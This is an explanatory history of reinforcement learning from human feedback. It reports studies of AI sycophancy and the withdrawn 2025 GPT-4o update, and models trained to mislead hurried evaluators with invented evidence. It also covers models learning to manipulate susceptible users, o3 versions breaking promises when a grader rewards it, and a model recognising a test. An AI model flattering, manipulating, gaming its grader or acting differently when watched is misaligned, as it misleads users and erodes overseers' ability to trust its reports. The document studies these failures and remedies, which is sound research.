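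Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgements for each. For each judgement, a labeller picked the best of four summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. The table shows how often labellers preferred the first summary in each pair.

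| Summaries compared | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, against human-written | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source, against human-written | 97% | 89% |
| Trained model, against first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The second row is the most revealing. The program copied the first three sentences of each text without summarising anything, yet labellers nearly always preferred its output to a person's summary. The researchers concluded that the labellers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind.

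The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, in which case the model deserved much of the labellers' approval. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a sentence copied from an article is usually still true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or joined facts wrongly.

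The other explanation is that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Finding a copied sentence in the source takes seconds, while checking a paraphrase means reading the whole text. This would help explain why human-written summaries did so badly, since people paraphrase. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the shortcut from the results and did not watch the labellers work. If they were right, the model's copying was partly approval-driven behaviour that exploited this shortcut.

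Scale AI, which employed the labellers, checked their work by mixing in questions with known answers and removed people who did badly on them. In an earlier version, labellers rated each summary from 1 to 10. When most of the correct ratings were 7 or 8, simple strategies could pass the check, and a person who always answered 7 might keep the job without reading the summaries.

### A reversed sign

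During the same project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward on a task where the model was supposed to continue stories cheerfully. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also affected the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and together the two effects kept the output in natural language. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

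In the reversed-sign case, the labellers had said clearly what they disliked and the reward model had learned it, but the program was then trained to produce it. This was not exploitation. Samuel's program would likewise have got better at losing if he had reversed the sign of piece advantage. Nobody approved of the output, so any labeller who saw it could have reported the problem, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests giving labellers a way to stop the training. A stop button would have done little about the summariser, because the labellers liked its output.

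### How a slight preference becomes a constant habit

A learner that copies a teacher's frequencies also copies a slight preference at its original size. Training on approval can make the preference far stronger. With the penalty β for drifting, the ideal result of training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For two kinds of response, this means

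odds after training = odds before × exp(score gap / β)

Suppose labellers slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, and the starting model agrees half the time. The table shows how often the model would agree after training, if the responses are otherwise equally good.

| Labellers choose the agreeing response | Score gap | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
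| 52% of the time | 0.08 | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weak penalty, if labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, the model will agree almost always. Real training usually stops short of this ideal result, and real responses differ in more than agreement. But the calculation shows why a preference that hardly matters in one labeller's work can dominate a model's behaviour.

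### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-studied behaviour of this kind. By 2022, researchers had noticed that larger language models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to favour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on tasks with free-form answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* says they looked for responses that matched the user's views, factual answers that shifted with what the user said, and repetition of the user's mistakes. In one test, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, one of the five assistants, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

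Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data and found that, in a public set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But the model whose training they followed was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Ordinary text contains plenty of polite agreement, so the model probably picked up part of the behaviour by imitation, as an accidental shortcut that approval then strengthened.

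*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence that approval can diverge from correctness, because it compares the same model before and after RLHF. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known answers, and people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each response. After RLHF, people approved of more responses, but no more of the responses were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

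The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. It also wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people wrote to check them. Like the robot's hand, these responses succeeded by affecting what the evaluator could see. Evaluators would have caught more of the errors with a whole day instead of the time limit, so the results apply to people working in a hurry, as paid labellers often do.

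Users can also teach a chatbot directly, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on such signals from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative behaviour where it won approval. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

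A learner that can tell its teachers apart can adapt to their different tastes, as Cobot did when User M entered the room, but it can also exploit their different weaknesses. Ordinary tests may not reveal this, because a sample of 100 users would include only about two of the susceptible ones. Language models played the users in these experiments, so the result shows what a model learns to do if such people exist, but not how many there are.

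### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

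OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, with invented scores, that the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' clicks give the honest reply 0.2 and the flattering one 1.0. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.52. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6, and a model trained on the total would learn to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

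OpenAI's account is less definite about the role of user feedback than many retellings of it. OpenAI wrote that this feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift, and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. It reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

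Automated evaluations before the release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

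### Measured sycophancy in 2026

Later models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined conversations in which people discussed a decision with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. It counted a response as sycophantic if it gave more considerations for the person's initial leaning than against it. It also measured agreement and flattery, and both showed sycophancy on average across 30 tasks. The averages combine the two models, so they don't show how much the newer one had improved.

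A model may agree with a user because its own assessment matches the user's or because the prompt pressures it to agree. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) separates these two cases by changing only the pressure in the prompt. For example, one user might write that a bridge design is surely safe, and another that the same design is surely unsafe. A model that judges the design should give both the same answer, so any shift measures sycophancy. Across six models, the shift was larger when the wording expressed more certainty.

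Other tests define sycophancy differently. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives up its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT measures excessive support for the way users like to see themselves. A single figure for how sycophantic models are in 2026 would therefore mean little.

People don't dislike all sycophancy, either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire over four studies, found that one component, excitement, was associated with a positive view of the model, while another, obsequiousness, was not. A thumbs-up button would therefore probably discourage grovelling but not enthusiastic agreement.

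### Graders that are not people

Much of today's reinforcement learning checks answers with a program instead of a labeller, but the learner can still come to depend on whatever produces its score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this the grader. It may be a reward model, a set of tests for a program, or a monitor that watches the model in use. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

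Such a model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves just like a model that does what they want. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI therefore set the grader's rewards against the developers' wishes, in the same kind of test that the dog trainer runs when she covers her face. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should sacrifice honesty to finish the task more often than the second.

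The subjects were saved versions from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that included no safety training. The researchers put the information into documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may not believe it, or may recognise that it is being tested. They then gave the copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
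|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version nearly always kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and seldom when it believed the opposite. On coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, responses changed comparatively little over the run, which suggests that the models were not just becoming more obedient to documents in general. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

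These were not the versions of o3 that the public used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as reward-seeking, more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and illustrates this with a toy model in which reward-seeking prevails if there is enough variety, even if it starts out very rare.

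A simplified calculation shows how training on many tasks can favor working out what the grader wants over learning each task. Suppose that each lesson in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its odds by 1.01, and that working out what the grader wants starts with odds 1,000 times lower than learning the task. With 1,000 lessons on one task, the odds of both strategies grow about 21,000-fold, so the ratio between them stays the same. With 100 lessons on each of ten tasks, the odds of learning any one task grow only 2.7-fold, while the odds of working out what the grader wants still grow 21,000-fold and become the higher of the two. The calculation assumes that lessons on one task teach nothing useful about the others. Variety would also favor a general habit of doing what people ask.

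More varied training would have stopped ALVINN from following the ditch, but it may reinforce a strategy that earns reward wherever there is a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader's judgments also gets full marks on the new tasks, so training has no errors to correct.

### Praise loops and flattery compared

A robot that circles for praise and a chatbot that flatters are both rewarded by the teacher's signal, whether or not they do the task. In both cases, better optimisation can make the result worse. When future reward counted as much as immediate reward, Knox and Stone's car collected more predicted praise but never reached the top of the hill.

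Positive circuits and flattery have different mechanisms, however. A positive circuit needs a reward for each step, so that the learner can add up many small ones. A chatbot in ordinary RLHF usually gets one score for a whole response, so it has nothing to add up. It learns to flatter because a single flattering response scores too highly, and it would learn this even if it ignored future rewards completely. Knox and Stone's main remedy, making the learner short-sighted, therefore doesn't prevent flattery. Loops like the Pong player's in 2017 could return where developers reward an agent for each step of a long task.

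RLHF's learned reward model is less of a difference than it may seem, because Knox and Stone had already built a robot to plan actions that maximised the reward it predicted from its teacher. But nobody builds a language model to form predictions about its grader, so Højmark and colleagues had to run an experiment to find out whether one had.

The new element in RLHF is that learners can exploit their teachers through language. Ho's teachers could see their dog walking in circles, and many stopped rewarding it. But a persuasive argument for a wrong answer changes the judgement that is supposed to catch the error, and a teacher who is being flattered may be the person least likely to object.

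### Remedies then and now

Some remedies limit how strongly the learner optimizes for the signal. Knox and Stone lowered the discount factor, but the robots then looked too little ahead to find a way around an obstacle. RLHF developers raise β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a high β keeps the model close to where it started, even on things it should learn.

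Other designs keep part of the score outside the teacher's control. Samuel fixed the weight of piece advantage by hand, and OpenAI's main reward signal served a similar purpose until other signals weakened its influence. When a program can check the answer, flattery doesn't raise the score, although the learner may find and exploit a fault in the program.

Frequent fresh feedback helped Christiano and colleagues, and it improved the summariser too. But it made careless labelling harder to catch in time, because the reward model had often learned from a bad labeller's choices before anyone identified that person. The researchers planned to collect judgements in batches instead, which gives more time for checks but leaves the learner with an uncorrected reward model for longer.

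The white lines that showed depth have no obvious equivalent for text. The closest is a prompt from Bhalla and Gligorić that has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. In their tests, this brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Some of the filters that Williams and colleagues tried also backfired, leading to subtler manipulation in certain settings.

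After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems even when users liked the model. Good tests also let researchers automate the search for remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, held up on tests the agents had not used, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

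All of this depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a newer model, gpt-5.5, faced a conflict between a user and a grader, treated it as a test, and wrote its code the user's way. A test that checked only the code would have counted this as a success.

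## Which findings RLHF inherited and which it found again

From 2017 on, OpenAI's researchers had many problems with labellers that people teaching checkers programs, robots and virtual dogs had already encountered. The researchers may have learned of these problems from the older studies or discovered them independently, and their reference lists give some evidence of which.

A finding counts as inherited if an early RLHF paper cites an earlier study of human teachers for it, as found again if an earlier study showed it but the paper reports it without such a citation, and as new if no earlier study showed it. If a paper cites TAMER only for its algorithm and then reports that people make mistakes, that finding counts as found again.

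This test shows what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they knew. They may have picked up an idea from a talk or a colleague without citing a paper for it. A citation can also mislead, because a researcher may find the older study only while writing up the results. The label "new" is the least certain, since a single forgotten experiment could show it to be wrong.

### Ranking what robots do

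RLHF's documented ancestor is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person compares examples of a program's behaviour and the program infers what the person wants. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In *APRIL* (2012), they explained the method's appeal with the example of robot swarms. An expert can hardly write a reward rule for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but can often say which of its attempts was better.

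Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues had a different reason for using preferences. In medicine, a reward rule has to assign a number to a patient's death. Any such number is fairly arbitrary, and its effect on the program's decisions is hard to examine except by trial and error. Their program learned from an ordering of the possible actions instead. Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed comparing short stretches of behaviour, although their experiments used a program in place of a person to make the comparisons.

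### Programming by Feedback

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues built a learner on the assumption that its user would make mistakes. It showed the user one behaviour at a time, and the user said whether each was better than the best so far.

In their model, a user has a threshold δ. If the better behaviour is worth more than the other by a margin z greater than δ, the user always chooses it. Below the threshold, the user chooses it with a probability of 1/2 + z/(2δ), which falls to a coin toss when the two are equally good. The learner doesn't know δ, so for each answer it treats every value from 0 to a maximum M as equally likely. For margins up to M, this gives

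P(user picks the better behaviour) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / z))

If M is 1, the learner expects the right answer 80% of the time for a margin of 0.25, 92% for a margin of 0.5, and always for a margin of 1 or more. Akrour and colleagues let the threshold vary between answers because, with a fixed threshold, a single large mistake could stop the learner from ever identifying what the user wanted. One wrong label had the same effect in the arch lesson. A varying threshold also suits a user who changes their mind, or several users who take turns.

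They tested this on a grid of 25 squares with a simulated user, varying both the user's error rate and the error rate the learner assumed. The results depended mainly on the user's real competence. To the researchers' surprise, users made more mistakes when the learner assumed they were more error-prone than they were. Because the learner then gave little weight to their answers, it improved slowly and kept showing them poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart. When it gave more weight to a competent user's answers, it soon had better behaviours to show, and the user's error rate fell.

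This result partly follows from the design of the simulated user, which made mistakes only on close comparisons. A labeller who sometimes clicks the wrong button would do so on easy comparisons too, and better examples wouldn't help.

The method needed few comparisons. On average, the learner balanced a pole after 2, compared with about 15 for Wilson's method, and rode a simulated bicycle after 15, compared with about 20. A small humanoid robot called Nao learned to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, after 10 comparisons in a simple version of the task and 24 in a harder one.

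### Two routes to deep learning

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that they collected comparisons much as Wilson had. Judged by these citations, RLHF inherited its central method, which is to fit a reward function to people's comparisons and train a learner to score well on it.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) applied the approach on a larger scale. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom and relied on features that people had chosen. The 2017 tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games played from the screen image. People also compared short clips instead of whole runs, which made it possible to collect about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

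*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites *Programming by Feedback* for its general approach but uses a different model of human error from Akrour's. It assumes that people answer 10% of questions at random, even when the choice is obvious, whereas Akrour's model assumes that the user never gets an obvious choice wrong. The 10% assumption fits lapses of attention, while Akrour's fits difficult judgements. The later paper cites no source for its assumption.

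On most of the Atari games, people's comparisons taught the program about as well as the same number of perfect comparisons, or slightly worse. Often they did only about as well as 40% fewer perfect comparisons. If random errors alone explained that 40%, Angluin and Laird's formula would put the error rate at about 11%. Christiano and colleagues also suspected disagreement between contractors and their uneven pace of work.

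*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to deep learning in the same year by a different method. People taught a program to play an Atari bowling game by approving and disapproving as they watched. Peter Stone, who had developed TAMER with Knox, was a co-author. Before any teaching, a neural network learned to compress two screen images, or 51,200 pixel values, into 100 numbers. The program stored each of the teacher's signals and trained on it repeatedly.

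Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then taught an agent for 15 minutes. Every agent learned to play at least as well as its teacher, and six played better. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in that time.

Deep TAMER inherited the older finding that people's feedback arrives late. Its teachers usually waited to see how many bowling pins had fallen, so Warnell and colleagues credited each signal to actions from the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds. This worked better than a distribution of delays suggested in Knox and Stone's 2009 paper. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, but their learner needed a few thousand steps, while Christiano's method needed around 10 million in a simulator. Language-model researchers nevertheless built on Christiano's method.

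### What the reference lists contain

Christiano and colleagues cite several studies in which people taught programs by approval, including Knox and Stone's 2009 TAMER paper and a later one on far-sighted learning, Knox's doctoral thesis, COACH, and work by Patrick Pilarski and colleagues on training a controller for an artificial limb. They discuss the algorithms but not what the studies found about teachers. COACH and Pilarski's method learn only while a person is giving feedback, which would be impractical in games that take thousands of hours to learn. TAMER learns a reward function, but had done so only in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues do not mention Samuel, Winston, Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen or the cloned pilots.

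*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) still cites TAMER, Deep TAMER and Wilson's paper as sources of methods. A year later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* mentions "a long history of work" on learning from people through interaction, but names none of the early studies. The oldest experiment with a human teacher that it cites is a 2016 study of dialogue, which it mentions when discussing whether to collect feedback continuously or in batches.

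The 2022 InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues traces RLHF back to the 2017 and 2018 papers on simulated robots and Atari games, and cites no work on human feedback from before 2016. A reader could still find Akrour's earlier work by following the references in Christiano's 2017 paper.

### The findings one by one

| Finding | Earliest case | Early RLHF report | Earlier teaching study cited for it? | Verdict |
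|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's comparisons can train a scoring function | Samuel, 1967 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, by Akrour and by Wilson | Inherited |
| Comparisons can teach better than scores | Tesauro, late 1980s | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No | Found again |
| Teachers make scattered mistakes | Samuel, 1967 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No | Found again |
| Teachers reward progress before the goal | TAMER, 2009 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No | Found again |
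| Part of the goal has to be fixed by hand | Samuel, 1959 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | No | Found again |
| People praise more than they blame | Sophie's Kitchen, 2006 | None | – | Not reported |
| Feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour | COACH, 2017 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | No | Found again |
| Teachers' judgements shift over time | Calendar Apprentice, 1994 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | No | Found again |
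| Pooling teachers can cause trouble | Cloned pilots, 1992 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No | Found again |
| A copying learner's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations | ALVINN, about 1990 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | No | Found again |
| A learner can earn approval without doing the task | Knox and Stone's praise loops, early 2010s | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No, only a 2016 paper on AI safety | Found again |
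| A learner can merely look as if it has done the task | None | OpenAI's grasping robot, 2017 | – | New |

Rewarding progress helped Christiano and colleagues train a program to play the driving game Enduro. The program had to overtake other cars, which it seldom managed by chance. People tended to prefer clips in which it made any progress towards overtaking, and the program learned better from these preferences than a standard algorithm did from the game's own score.

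In the 2019 paper, the goal set by hand was a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers asked labellers to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They took the penalty from then-recent work on generating music and dialogue. It did part of the job of piece advantage in Samuel's program by supplying something the learned part of the score left out.

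The same paper observes that a model trained on examples is more likely to end up in situations the examples don't cover when dialogues are longer. Its researchers also collected new comparisons of text from the current model, which is DAgger's remedy applied to the reward model.

Labellers' 1-to-10 scores drifted during that project as people got used to the changing model's output. The COACH study had measured a similar effect two years earlier. Comparisons reduce this problem because a labeller with rising standards can still say which of two texts is better.

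What labellers look for can change as well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* calls this "labeler drift" and describes a check for it. Most batches of work included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model. Neither source changed, so if labellers chose the human summaries 60% of the time in one month and 70% a few months later, the difference would have to come from the labellers or from chance.

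### Where the bias towards praise went

None of these papers reports that people praise more than they blame. Comparisons make this habit hard to see, because a labeller who would praise nearly everything in two clips still has to choose one.

The praise loops that Knox and Stone found could return in another form, though, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to each useful step and −0.5 to each useless one. A 10-step walk to a goal then earns 5, and 100 steps of wandering earn −50. Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change the model's predictions for comparisons between clips of equal length, but the walk now earns 15 and the wandering earns 50, so the learner gets more reward by wandering.

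Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and removed early endings from their tasks. If every run lasts 100 steps, adding 1 to the reward at each step raises every total by 100, so it no longer favours wandering. Knox and Stone had made their task unending to deal with praise loops. Christiano and colleagues arrived at nearly the same remedy without mentioning that problem. They removed early endings because the moment when a run ends can give the program information about its task.

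### Did the neglect matter?

Critics can read the table as a list of lessons that RLHF researchers could have found in earlier papers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) criticises RLHF mainly for what it inherited without examining. RLHF's optimisation methods come from control theory, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but it applies them to human preferences, which change over time. Thomaz and colleagues had tested much the same assumption on Sophie's teachers 17 years earlier and found that it did not hold.

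Lambert and colleagues name one neglected field, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. They attribute the neglect mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. But the 2017 paper had discussed the approach and ruled it out for behaviours that people can't demonstrate.

Lambert and his co-authors trace their history from a logic textbook of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham to modern control theory, and the early RLHF work they cite dates from 2017. Lambert's later book also draws on economics, including Amartya Sen's 1973 article on behaviour and preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes many studies that still use the term "preference-based", several of them on robots, so the two literatures have at least begun to be cited together.

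RLHF researchers had a good reason to pass over the older algorithms. Eighteen people taught Sophie, nine took part in the study of the robot Simon, and most of the tasks were tiny. People could not have trained InstructGPT by using a mouse to score every word. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 cost of computing.

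This defence is weaker for findings about people. A labeller's standards can shift whether the learner is a cartoon dog or a large language model, and the shift is easy to check for. But knowing about a fault doesn't always prevent it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling, and its summariser probably did so anyway. The researchers blamed poor quality control, which reading more of the earlier work would not have fixed.

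The problem with pooling people's judgements is perhaps the best candidate for a lesson that came late to RLHF. In 2000, Cobot had a separate learner for each user. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the combined judgements of about 40 contractors. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so much of the disagreement between contractors was never recorded. They acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text particularly affects a minority group. But separate learners are hard to provide, because most of Cobot's users gave too little feedback for it to learn anything about them.

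Some of the older knowledge reached RLHF later through the people who had it. Knox, who had named positive circuits with Stone, went on to study how people choose between clips. Robotics researchers also routinely test with faulty simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five kinds of simulated user from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. One chooses partly at random, one gives too much weight to the end of a clip, one gives wrong answers by accident, one skips questions, and one calls similar clips equal. Unlike COACH's human teachers, none of the five becomes harder to please as the robot improves.
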